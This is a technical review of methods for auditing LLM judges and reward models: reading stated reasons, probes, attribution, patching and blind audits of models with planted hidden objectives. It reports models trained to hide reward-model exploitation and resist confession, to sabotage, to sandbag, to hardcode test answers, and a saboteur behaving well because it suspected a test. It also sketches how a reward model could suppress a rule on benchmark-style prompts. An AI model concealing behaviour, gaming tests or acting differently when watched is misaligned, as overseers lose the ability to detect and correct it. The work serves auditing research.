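Reading a judge's reasons has a large advantage over probes and attribution methods because it can reveal features nobody thought to look for. A probe for sycophancy responds only to what its labels describe, but a sentence such as "the reference to the almanac suggests careful research" would draw attention to the lamplighter rule. In the label studies, someone reading Qwen's factual verdicts would soon have noticed education, but also ethnicity, which made no overall difference. A stated reason is therefore best treated as a hypothesis, which the auditor can test by changing the feature and grading again.

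Clean reasons are much weaker evidence. Suppose a hidden rule affects one comparison in 1,000, and the judge discloses it in 25% of those cases, the rate that Chen and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The chance that an auditor reads 1,000 pieces of reasoning and sees no mention of the rule is

$$(1 - 0.001\times 0.25)^{1000} \approx 0.78.$$

If the auditor had thought there was a 10% chance of such a rule, finding nothing would lower that only to about 8%. If a rule affects half of all comparisons and has the same disclosure rate, the chance of finding no mention of it in 30 pieces of reasoning is about 2%. Reading the reasoning is therefore a reasonable test for common influences that tend to appear in it. It is a weak test for rare influences, and it cannot detect those that never appear, such as the effect of the date labels on GPT-4o.

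The calculation also assumes that the chance of disclosure is independent for each piece of reasoning. That assumption would fail for a judge trained not to mention a particular rule, or for one that writes differently when it detects an audit.

### Sampling, wording and length

Written reasons also give the auditor much more to check. A reward model returns one score for a given text. A judge that reasons first may write something different on each run, and its overall chance of giving verdict $v$ is an average over everything it might write:

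$$P(v\mid x)=\sum_t P(t\mid x)\,P(v\mid x,t).$$

There are too many of those texts to add up, so the auditor has to sample. If the judge prefers each answer in a pair about half the time, detecting a five-percentage-point change in that rate with reasonable confidence takes about 1,600 runs with each set of labels. Auditors can spread the runs over many pairs to estimate an average effect, but that doesn't help much in detecting a rule that affects only a few of them. Setting the temperature to zero, as all three label studies did, removes most of the variation by making the model take the most likely token at every step. But the auditor then sees only one of the texts that the judge might write in normal use.

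A judge's prompt adds another source of variation. A reward model generally takes its input in one fixed format, while anyone can reword a judge's instructions, reverse the order of the answers or ask for a score instead of a letter. With two orders, three verdict formats and ten sets of criteria, an auditor would have 60 versions to test. Changing the wording can change many verdicts. On the same unlabelled pairs, Gemma-2-9B declared no ties under Tapwal and colleagues' baseline prompt and 840 under their structured prompt, although both prompts allowed ties.

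Longer reasoning gives a monitor more chances to catch something, as the Astra tests suggest, but it is not necessarily more faithful. Young notes that Chen and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning to be longer on average. Longer reasoning also gives an auditor of the internals more places to look. In a network with 64 sublayers, a 100-token answer passes through 6,400 combinations of sublayer and position where a rule could act. If the judge writes 500 tokens of reasoning about it, those add another 32,000.

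Activation patching becomes harder for the same reason. If a patch changes one word early in the reasoning, everything after it may change, so the patched and original runs no longer match position by position. The auditor can force the judge to keep its original words, but then the patch can't affect the verdict by changing what the judge writes.

The auditor can, however, edit the reasoning. In work that Young describes, Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted the reasoning of Claude models and found that how much the reasoning affected the answer varied substantially between tasks. An auditor could similarly remove the sentence about air pressure from the Everest judge's reasoning and let the judge finish. If the verdict changes, that sentence mattered. If it doesn't, the verdict may have been determined before the judge started writing, which tests on its activations could check,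 or the rest of the reasoning may have compensated for the missing sentence, as backup components can in patching experiments.

### Reasoning reward models

Reasoning reward models write their reasons before the score, so the label studies, which mostly tested justifications written afterward, provide little evidence about them. The hint experiments are more relevant, but they used models that answer questions, so applying their results to graders is an extrapolation.

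There is a reason for caution in how reinforcement learning trains these models. In the simplest version, the grader earns a reward $R(v)$ when its verdict matches the human preference, and training follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(v)\,\nabla\log P(t,v\mid x)\big].$$

The reward depends only on the verdict $v$. If the grader picks the right Everest answer because of its length but writes that the physics is better, training reinforces both the choice and the explanation. The objective doesn't favour a true explanation over a false one that leads to the same verdict. A developer could add a reward for accurate explanations, but would then need a way to check them.

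A developer can train a reasoning reward model with one grading prompt and keep using that prompt, so an auditor has fewer versions to test than with a prompted judge. The sampling problem remains, even in hybrid models whose reasoning feeds a reward head. An auditor can split a hybrid model's score along $w$, as in an ordinary reward model, but each split applies to only one sampled piece of reasoning.

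An auditor could easily adapt the label-swapping test by attaching false dates to answers, swapping the dates, and recording how far the score moves and, when it moves, whether the reasoning mentions the date. Since disclosure varied so much between model families in Young's experiments, the auditor would need to measure it separately for each grader.

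## The same tests on fifty chat-model judges and nine reward models

Nadaf tested only reward models, and the studies of written reasons covered only models that answer in text. Mukherjee and Sitaram applied one set of tools to both kinds of grader. They studied 64 open-weight evaluators with 0.36 to 405 billion parameters: 50 chat-model judges (a few fine-tuned for judging), nine reward models, and five very large judges whose activations they could read but not edit. They edited activations in 41 of the 50 judges and five of the nine reward models. The nine include Nadaf's two models, or close relatives of them, but Mukherjee and Sitaram don't name the five they edited.

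Eight of the 14 datasets contain pairs of answers with a human preference, and the other six contain rubric scores, ratings and multilingual pairs. Nearly all the results concern judges. The evidence on reward models consists of a few sentences, some in an appendix.

### Verdicts worse than guessing

Mukherjee and Sitaram examined each judge at the position where it is about to give its verdict. They used the logit lens, which applies the judge's final steps (normalisation and the unembedding rows for the verdict letters) to the residual stream after every layer. This gives one provisional verdict per layer. A "lens probe" then learns from human labels how much weight to give each layer, using 41 parameters for a 40-layer model. A second probe uses the residual stream itself, compressed to 48 numbers.

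The largest gap between these probes and the verdicts appeared on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs good answers with worse ones that look better. A similar pair would be the short, correct Everest answer and three polished paragraphs that conclude with 100 °C. The judges' accuracy against the human labels was 0.483, or 0.456 after averaging over both answer orders to cancel position bias, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The lens probe reached 0.758 and the residual-stream probe reached 0.846. On LLMBar's easy part, the median judge scored 0.89.

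But a rule that always prefers the shorter answer scores 0.799 there without any neural network, so the probes may have learned little more than length. To check, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features $s$ of each pair, including length, position and formatting, and subtracted whatever a linear regression could predict from them:

$$\tilde h = h - Bs.$$

A residual-stream probe trained on the remainder $\tilde h$ scored 0.686, while a control trained on shuffled labels scored 0.507. About half of the probe's margin over its control remained. The remainder could still contain unmeasured surface features, or nonlinear traces of the nine measured ones.

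The table shows all eight benchmarks. The length column gives the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the answers' lengths.

| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict | Verdict, both orders | Lens probe | Residual-stream probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
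| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |

On the last four benchmarks, the lens probe is within two points of asking the judge twice. Its gain over the single verdict rises with the length column (Spearman 0.90), and Mukherjee and Sitaram propose that column as an easy test of whether reading the internals is worthwhile. Part of the correlation is expected, because where length predicts the labels, any probe trained on those labels can exploit length too. On RewardBench 2, the nine surface features alone predict the label 98% of the time, and after they were removed, the probe beat its shuffled control by only 0.086.

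*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, by Maiya, Liu and colleagues, also reports that preferences are easier to read from activations than from verdicts, across four model families and six datasets. The size of the effect depends heavily on the data. Mukherjee and Sitaram found almost no gain on HH-RLHF, and a linear probe on a different frozen model got only 61.5% on the same dataset in Kirin's *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026).

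### Forcing the judge to pick a letter

Mukherjee and Sitaram take the verdict from the scores of the possible verdict tokens, even if the judge would have started its reply with another word. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested this shortcut on five judges with up to 8 billion parameters. On JudgeBench, three Qwen3 judges would not have started with a verdict token on 12% to 49% of pairs. Forcing a choice on those pairs mostly returned whichever answer was shown first. Swapping the order of the answers changed the preferred answer on 829 of 924 such pairs, compared with 439 when the judge could write out its reply.

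This matters less for the 0.456 on LLMBar than for the paper's figures on position bias. In seven of ten conditions, the forced choice changed accuracy by less than a point, and Qwen3-8B always opened with a verdict token on LLMBar. Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges may have followed the expected format less often. In a separate experiment, only 0.3% of one 24-billion-parameter judge's outputs were in that format before they fine-tuned it.

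*Opening LLM Judges* reports position-flip rates of 0.95 to 1.0 in an appendix table. The position-flip rate is the share of pairs on which swapping the answers changes which one the judge prefers. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, found rates of 0.17 to 0.50 in four small judges that wrote brief reasoning first. The high rates are also hard to reconcile with Mukherjee and Sitaram's own patching experiment. They ran a judge on the same pair in both orders and copied the residual stream at the verdict position from one run into the other. At the last layer, this makes the judge give the letter from the other run. If a judge picked the first slot nearly every time, both runs would usually give the same letter and the patch would change nothing. Yet in 39 of the 41 judges, patching at some depth changed the verdict on most pairs.

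The patches first changed the verdict at a median of 0.58 of the way through the network, while the logit lens first read the final verdict at about 0.91. So the middle layers hold information that can decide the verdict, but in a form that the last step can't yet read. The 0.58 is approximate because it comes from ten depths and 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

### Attribution in judges and reward models

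Mukherjee and Sitaram ranked each model's components once by attribution and once by how much knocking each one out changed the output. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.31 in the 41 judges and 0.32 in the reward models.

Attribution was therefore about equally poor in both, and the single reward direction gave attribution no visible advantage in the reward models. These figures also don't support Nadaf's conjecture that attribution fails more sharply in reward models. But the two groups may differ more than the figures suggest. The judges' figure has a confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.33, while the reward models' figure has no reported interval and comes from edits to only five models.

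The cause lies before the last step. In the judges, attribution peaked around layer 30, while the knockouts had their largest effect around layer 18. Mukherjee and Sitaram traced the effect of bias through the network and found that 82% of it reached the output indirectly, through later components. Attribution leaves out this indirect effect. Replacing $u_A-u_B$ with $w$ doesn't change this, because both directions apply only at the last step. The MLPs carried more of the indirect effect than attention did, which agrees with a concurrent study of judge circuits by Feldhus and colleagues.

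A correlation of 0.32 is still well above the averages of −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM in the reward-lens study. Sample size could explain much of the difference, since each average comes from only three preference pairs. If the three are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval for ArmoRM is about −0.58 to 0.52, which includes 0.32. The interval for Skywork is about −0.73 to 0.21, which excludes 0.32, so sample size alone is a less convincing explanation there.

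The methods also differ. Mukherjee and Sitaram knocked components out, whereas Nadaf patched in activations from another response and may have missed the final token, which would hide the effects of late components. Missing those effects can turn a positive correlation between attributions and effects negative. For example, if five components have attributions of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and true effects of 4, 5, 1, 3 and 2, the rank correlation is 0.6. If the first two are late components and the experiment records their effects as zero, the correlation drops to −0.87.

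Mukherjee and Sitaram had a misleading result of their own. An earlier calculation from stored activations gave a correlation of about 0.97 for reward models, which would have made attribution look almost perfect. They attribute it to a "random-head artifact" that a null check exposed, and explain no further. One way to produce such a number is to subtract a component's stored contribution $c_i$ from the final vector and apply the head again. Leaving normalisation aside, the reward changes by

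$$w\cdot z - w\cdot(z-c_i) = w\cdot c_i,$$

which is the attribution itself. The two rankings would agree even if $w$ were random, because no later layer has had a chance to respond. Whatever happened in this case, an auditor should repeat the calculation with a random head before trusting a correlation near 1.

### Middle layers against the reward head

In the reward models, a middle layer correlated with human labels more strongly than the final score did. The Spearman correlation was 0.355 at the best layer and 0.055 at the reward head. If half of the responses are labeled "preferred", a preferred response outscores a dispreferred one about 70% of the time at a correlation of 0.355 and about 53% of the time at 0.055.

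The 0.055 is strangely low for reward models, given that ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench. Adversarial data like LLMBar could explain it, but the paper doesn't give the dataset, the number of examples or how the middle layer was read. A faulty reward head could also explain it. Common software fills in a missing head with random weights, and a random head would score close to chance. If "random-head artifact" refers to this problem, the 0.055 needs the same check as the 0.97.

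Choosing the best layer after seeing the results also inflates its score. With 80 examples, for instance, chance moves a correlation by about 0.11 up or down, and the best of ten independent readings would be about 0.17 too high on average. Neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the real inflation would be smaller. Choosing the layer on separate data would avoid it.

This finding can be consistent with Nadaf's, even though the gap between good and bad answers there opened only around layer 29 of Skywork's 32. Nadaf measured the size of the gap along $w$, whereas a rank correlation depends only on order. If layer 16 separates two answers by 0.3 and the last layer separates them by 6, layer 16 is far below Nadaf's halfway mark but still orders the answers correctly. The middle-layer reading may also have used a direction other than $w$.

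If the result holds, an auditor who reads only along $w$ at the last layer can't tell whether the model failed to recognise a bad answer or recognised it and rewarded it anyway, even though that reading accounts for the entire score. For example, the wrong Everest answer with the lamplighter phrase scores 3.7. If a middle-layer probe trained on human labels and rescaled to the same units gave it 0.7, the auditor could infer from the three-point difference that something other than apparent quality raised the score, even if nobody had thought of the phrase.

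In practice, the rule would be hard to find by comparing the probe with the score. If the rule affects one pair in 1,000, and ordinary biases and probe errors make the probe and the score disagree on 200 of those 1,000 pairs, the auditor has to read 200 disagreements, at most one of which comes from the rule. The same comparison works on a judge, with the verdict in place of the score, so it isn't a reason to prefer the reward head. It also doesn't show that the model used the probe's direction. In the judges, the depth at which patching first changed the verdict had almost no correlation (0.06) with how much the probe improved on the verdict.

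### The 0.80 figure for early commitment

The same appendix table has a "CoT pre-commit" row with a value of about 0.80. This appears to mean that in roughly 80% of reasoning traces, the judge's verdict was fixed before it wrote the reasoning. That would be a serious problem for anyone auditing a judge by reading its reasoning. But the paper describes the measurement only as "frac. before" and doesn't report which judges or data it used, how it detected an early verdict, or how often that verdict would match the final one by chance.

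The chance rate could be high. If a judge picks the first answer 80% of the time, always guessing "the first" predicts 80% of its verdicts without using its activations. A convincing test would compare predictions from the early activations with that guess. It would also check whether editing those activations changes the verdict the judge gives after writing its reasoning.

Early commitment is plausible on other grounds. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a growing group of studies that use probes to read a model's answer from its activations before the reasoning begins. But *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out that when a judge reasons first, its verdict token copies a decision already stated in the text. A probe just before that token might therefore pick up the conclusion the judge has just written. To test for early commitment, an auditor has to read the activations before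 the first word of reasoning.

### Single answers and rubric scores

A judge that rates single answers against a rubric resembles a reward model more closely than a judge that compares two answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that rubric scores form late, at 0.9 to 1.0 of the network's depth. *Beyond Scores* (2026) similarly found that ratings emerge abruptly in two single-answer judges, at layer 26 of 32 in the one built on Llama-3-8B and layer 25 of 32 in the one built on Mistral-7B.

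Reading the internals gave no advantage on two rubric benchmarks in Indian languages. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted this because the judge sees only one answer at a time, so it can't favour one answer over another for its length or position. But the judges' scores had correlations of −0.006 and 0.013 with the human scores, and the probes had correlations of 0.017 and −0.053. With 80 human scores per benchmark, all four are indistinguishable from zero. Because neither the output nor the activations predicted the human scores, the test provides little evidence about whether the output loses information.

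The judges' poor results are puzzling because judges in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) reached 58% to 66% of human agreement on subjective rubrics from two Indic benchmarks. Scoring one answer at a time also doesn't fully explain the null result, since a judge can rate a long answer higher without seeing a shorter one beside it. The reward models also score single answers, yet their middle layer supposedly did much better than the output.

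Some researchers have found gains when judges rate single answers. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, found that judges' ratings were unstable and bunched near the top of the scale. They derived finer scores from the probabilities of the possible ratings and from probes on the activations. Mukherjee and Sitaram accept that such miscalibration is another way the output can lose information, and that their length test wouldn't detect it.

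### Biases that the researchers could remove

When Mukherjee and Sitaram knew which bias to look for, they could often find and reduce it. They ranked attention heads by their effect on position bias and switched off the top ones, which reduced the bias by 33% to 54%. Switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%, and this comparison is stronger evidence that the top heads contribute to the bias than the ranking alone. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias on others by 51%, so the result isn't specific to one dataset. Still, if they measured the bias with forced verdicts, some of these heads may only supply a default letter when the judge had not yet reached a verdict.

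For length bias, they trained a probe to find a direction $\hat u$ that tracks length and removed it from the activations:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u .$$

The measured bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter answers, but agreement with human labels didn't change. If length bias had caused many of the wrong verdicts, removing it should have corrected some of them. Perhaps the edit also removed useful information, or the judges relied on other features that usually accompany length. The direction affects the output, but that doesn't establish that it explains the mistakes.

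The paper reports these two removals only for judges. Position bias doesn't arise in a reward model that scores answers separately, and it remains untested whether removing a length direction works as well in such a model.

Both biases are easy to label, since swapping two answers reveals position bias and counting words measures length. Shaik and colleagues used the swap labels to train probes that predict, from one ordering of the answers, whether a judge's preference will flip. A probe trained on JudgeBench and applied unchanged to MT-Bench ranked a flipping pair above a stable one 69% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge.

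Probes for human preference transfer less well. When Mukherjee and Sitaram moved one from LLMBar to RewardBench 2, its result fell short by 0.29, and probes trained on seven benchmarks beat the judge's verdicts on the eighth in only one of eight cases. Transfer between judges was somewhat better. A probe trained on the other judges improved on an unseen judge's LLMBar verdicts by 0.08, but was slightly worse than the judge's verdicts on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2. An auditor would therefore usually need human labels from the kind of data the grader will be used on.

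Mukherjee and Sitaram planted no hidden objective in any of the 64 models, so their success with position and length is little evidence that their tests could find an unnamed rule.

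## Blind audits of models with a planted hidden objective

A more direct test is to plant a rule in a model, give the model to auditors without telling them the rule, and see whether they find it. The researchers can then check the auditors' report against the rule they planted. Because the auditors don't know the rule, they can't label examples of it, write pairs that isolate it or train a probe on it. Nearly every success described so far began with one of those steps. In *SAFER*, for example, the researchers had flipped the labels themselves.

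Planted rules are imperfect test cases, however. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditBench* that briefly training a model on one behaviour changes only a small part of its internal representations. That may make a planted rule easier to find than one that emerged from ordinary training.

### A chat model trained to exploit imaginary biases

The best-known blind audit is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They audited a chat model, and reward models come into the study only because the chat model had learned false claims about them. (The Marks whose team applied SAEs to small Pythia models is a different person.)

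Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model and describe its training in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The model first learned from synthetic documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. One, listed in *Diff Mining* (2026), is that reward models rate recipes higher for including chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate. Further training taught the model to exploit these biases and to hide that it was. Concealment served the same objective as adding chocolate, because another invented bias was that reward models give extremely low scores to responses admitting that flaws in training might have affected the model.

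Both versions of the training left out a few of the biases. The rebuilt model also exploited these omitted biases more after training, so it had learned something more general than the specific biases the training covered.

Four teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and it failed. This is weak evidence that access to internals helps, because it compares three teams with one. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team without access. The training data also included the documents describing the biases, so a team could in principle have found the objective by searching those documents, without examining the model's activations.

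Questioning the model also helped, mainly through unusual prompts. In one technique, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In another, it continues a third-person text about an assistant that behaves strangely. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the original study found information about the biases in 1.2% of samples with the first technique and 11.4% with the second. At a rate of 1.2%, 100 samples would have a 70% chance of including at least one revealing text. In the rebuilt model, both techniques almost entirely failed after the concealment training. *Split Personality Training* also reports, from its 2026 evaluation, that the model with concealment training admitted to reward hacking 0% of the time under the paper's baseline questioning.

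The original audit used an SAE trained partly on the synthetic documents. For the rebuilt model, Sheshadri and colleagues used a public SAE trained on ordinary chats with the base model. They added up each feature's activation at the start of the assistant's turn and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One feature fired when the model gave a country's population unprompted, used needless decimals or recommended a film. It also fired on the documents about these biases. But they already knew the objective when they picked this feature, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a blind team.

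*Diff Mining* compared the scores that models give to possible next tokens, without looking at activations. The comparison surfaced "Kotlin" and "chocolate", which each match one of the invented biases.

Someone auditing a reward model could search its training data and inspect its activations, but could not compare its next-token scores or ask it to write a user's message.

### Replacing the human teams with agents

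A human team can audit a given model blind only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes language-model agents that can start afresh each time. An agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden objective from the Marks audit in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

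If each run independently succeeds 13% of the time, the chance that at least one of four runs succeeds is 43%. Pooling may therefore help mostly by allowing more attempts, although the combining step still has to select the right answer. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to success. It also developed the agents on the same audit it used to test them, which may have inflated the results.

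In one example, an agent used interpretability tools to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then asked for travel advice about Switzerland, and the model suggested packing bottled water. The same two steps would work for a reward model. An auditor could use the reward model's activations to find a suspicious phrase, then add the phrase to ordinary answers and see whether their scores rise.

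A separate Anthropic agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations found seven of ten planted behaviours. It found them by producing many possibly concerning transcripts, which a person then had to review.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench allows a broader comparison, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B made by planting each of 14 hidden behaviours in four ways. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many responses. Others, such as giving Anthropic researchers nothing but positive feedback, appear only in particular contexts.

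Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to confess, using either ordinary fine-tuning on evasive replies or a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions. They report that KTO reduced the confession rate from about 51% to 2% in models trained on documents, and from about 9% to 1% in models trained on conversations.

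The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one additional tool. After investigating, it made up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language model checked whether any was right. Each set-up had 896 runs, 16 per target. The table shows the overall success rates from the text of Sheshadri and colleagues' revised paper.

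| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of a reply, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three methods, without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

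The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Each used a varied batch of prompts written by a second language model, and without those prompts the same methods did no better than ordinary chat.

In AuditBench, access to internals did not beat good questioning. The five tools that used internals were two kinds of steering, SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's activations in words). On the easiest targets, those trained on documents and with the weaker concealment training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Against KTO-trained models, they did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of target.

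SAEs did help in some cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The auditing agent identified this in one of 16 runs using chat alone, and in eight when it also saw SAE features related to AI governance. But it did so in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two tools that used generated prompts. Another model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding test answers. The SAE showed features for the problems' input and output formats, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

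The SAE tool also read activations on only 50 generic prompts, which may not activate the features of a behaviour that appears only in unusual contexts. This may be one reason SAEs did worse here than Anthropic's experience with its agents would suggest. In the original Marks audit, the SAE was trained on documents about the objective, and the objective could show up in any of 52 biases.

The three most successful tools need the model to generate text, so they could work on a chat-model judge but not on a reward model. They may still help little with a judge, because most of their advantage came from models trained on documents that describe the behaviour, where text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs. A grader that picked up a hidden rule from preference pairs would have learned it from examples, so its closest equivalents in AuditBench are the models trained on conversations.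 For those with KTO concealment, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier. An auditor that always submitted the same ten common faults, without contacting the model, would succeed 21% of the time if its list happened to cover three of the 14 behaviours. That is close to the 22.2% that real runs averaged on the hardest group of models. A test of this kind needs such an auditor as a baseline. It also needs models with nothing planted in them, because AuditBench doesn't penalise wrong guesses.

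### Clean models and false alarms

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and used two benign versions as controls. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor then had two hours to classify the five models.

The auditor classified all five models correctly, which coin flips would do one time in 32. The auditor was more than 97% confident about each saboteur, but also gave the benign models a nonzero chance of being saboteurs, because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. The agent's own summaries and average scores flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but it disappeared when the agent averaged over thousands of transcripts. The human found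 it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

If a reward model has a rule that affects one pair in 1,000, an average over all pairs will hide it in the same way, so the auditor should look at the extreme cases first. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, so they were much easier to catch than a model with a hidden objective is likely to be.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) looked for models that deliberately underperform in tests. Training such a model briefly on the task can expose it by making its score jump, but this sometimes raised benign models' scores too, risking false alarms. The auditors did not try SAEs during the game because training one for each model would have taken too long. The researchers tried them afterwards, knowing which models were sandbagging, and remained largely divided on whether SAEs would have helped.

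### When a judge recognises a test

An audit can also fail because the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behaves differently. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs had to decide whether to carry out an unauthorised deployment. In its reasoning, the model wrote that refusing would build trust if this was a test, asked whether it was one, and decided to refuse.

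*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) measures how often models' answers show signs that the model knew it was being tested. GPT-5.4 read answers to factual questions and rated each from 0 to 100 for such signs. Across ten model checkpoints, the ratings clustered at 0 and around 98. For the post-trained versions of Olmo3, an open model family, most ratings were in the high cluster.

A chat-model judge, GPT-5.4, gave these ratings. Its instructions described the task as "a factual evaluation" and left out the conservative tie-breaking rule that the study used on a coarser scale, so the high cluster might partly reflect how the judge used the scale. The ratings also measure what the answers reveal, not whether the models would have answered differently outside a test.

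*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) distinguishes between a model inferring that the user's purpose is to evaluate it and a model merely noticing that a question looks like one from a benchmark. A language model labeled written reasoning for both kinds of recognition. A human annotator agreed with it on whether either kind was present in 47 of 50 traces, including all 15 that it had marked as showing neither. With only 15 such traces, the true rate of missed awareness could still be as high as about 18%. Reading the traces also can't reveal awareness that a model never writes down.

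A chat-model judge is a difficult case for this method. Its normal job is evaluation, so its reasoning will be full of words such as "assess" and "criteria" whether or not it suspects a test. The same study notes that routine reasoning about assessing an answer can look like evaluation awareness. An auditor needs to know specifically whether the judge has recognised that it is itself being tested.

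A judge might recognise an audit from pairs that differ in one conspicuous respect, such as padding or an author label. The judge that secretly favours its own model family could then grade fairly during the audit and favour that family again afterwards. Its written reasons might not mention the suspicion, just as judges in Marioriyad and colleagues' experiments rarely mention the labels that shift their verdicts. Neither of the two studies of evaluation awareness measured it in models that were grading, so how often judges recognise an audit is unknown.

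### Fine-tuning as a test for concealed behaviour

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose a test that may still work when prompting fails. They trained five small models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the responses. One, for instance, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. They also trained five matching controls, and ten kinds of prompting attack drew out the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates in the two groups.

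The researchers then fine-tuned each model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but updated only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable weights. The idea is that a model that already has the behaviour needs less change to show it openly. If $e_p$ is the strength of the behaviour after this restricted training and $e_1$ its strength after full training, the measure is

$$R = \frac{e_p}{e_1}.$$

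With 5% of the weights, every model with a hidden behaviour learned to show it more strongly than its control. The test also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted: Qwen3.6-35B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. At 5%, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour, but 0.00 for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large prompt search had failed to trigger.

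The auditor needs to suspect the behaviour, but doesn't need to know its trigger or have exact examples of it for training. On seven AuditBench models, Kane and colleagues used examples that were only related to the hidden behaviour and could still distinguish the models from the unmodified one. They chose these seven partly because the models had clearly shown their behaviour beforehand, and they did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

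The same idea could apply to graders. An auditor might fine-tune a reward model on a few pairs that favour a suspected feature and compare its learning speed with that of a clean control. This could help detect a rule that depends on an unknown trigger. It would be pointless for an unconditional rule, since adding the feature and rescoring would reveal the rule. Nobody appears to have tried this method on a reward model.

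### Whether a reward model can respond to a test

A reward model writes nothing and plans no actions, so it can't decide to behave well until an audit is over. But its score can still depend on whether the input looks like a test. Let $q(x,y)$ be the model's ordinary score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. Let $p(y)$ be 1 if the response contains the lamplighter phrase and 0 otherwise, and let $t(x)$ be 1 if the prompt looks like a benchmark question and 0 otherwise. A reward model could compute

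$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + 3\,p(y)\,\big(1-t(x)\big).$$

The phrase adds three points on every prompt except benchmark questions, where it adds nothing. A reward model could learn this difference without any awareness or intention. If someone tampered with preference pairs from customer chats but left the benchmark-style pairs alone, a model that learned to tell the two kinds apart would fit the training data better. The trunk of a reward model often comes from a chat model, so it may already contain the information needed to distinguish them.

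In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, the reward model Poisoned-Reward-7B applies a bad rule when the prompt contains the trigger "SUDO". A prompt cue could also have the reverse effect, with a reward model that stops applying a rule when the prompt looks like a benchmark.

An auditor can test for this by writing one question in two ways, $x_T$ in the style of a benchmark and $x_D$ in the style of a real user, and scoring the same two responses under both:

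$$\big[r(x_T,y_1)-r(x_T,y_2)\big]-\big[r(x_D,y_1)-r(x_D,y_2)\big].$$

If $y_1$ is $y_2$ with the phrase added, and neither the phrase nor the style affects the ordinary scores, the result is $0-3=-3$. One response's raw scores can't be compared across the two prompts, because only score differences within a prompt are meaningful. For this test, the auditor must still guess the phrase and write a prompt that the model treats as coming from a user.

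The second requirement is easier to meet when the auditor has the texts that the reward model scored during training. The auditor can edit those texts, so the test inputs will look almost exactly like normal ones. The same approach works for a judge if its operator keeps the prompts. The reward model's remaining advantage is that repeating this test on thousands of pairs takes little compute.

### The missing audit of a reward model

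As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a blind audit of a reward model with a planted preference. The experiments on Poisoned-Reward-7B come closest. Highlighting the three tokens that contributed most to the suspicious SAE features consistently identified the trigger, but the researchers had needed the trigger to find those features.

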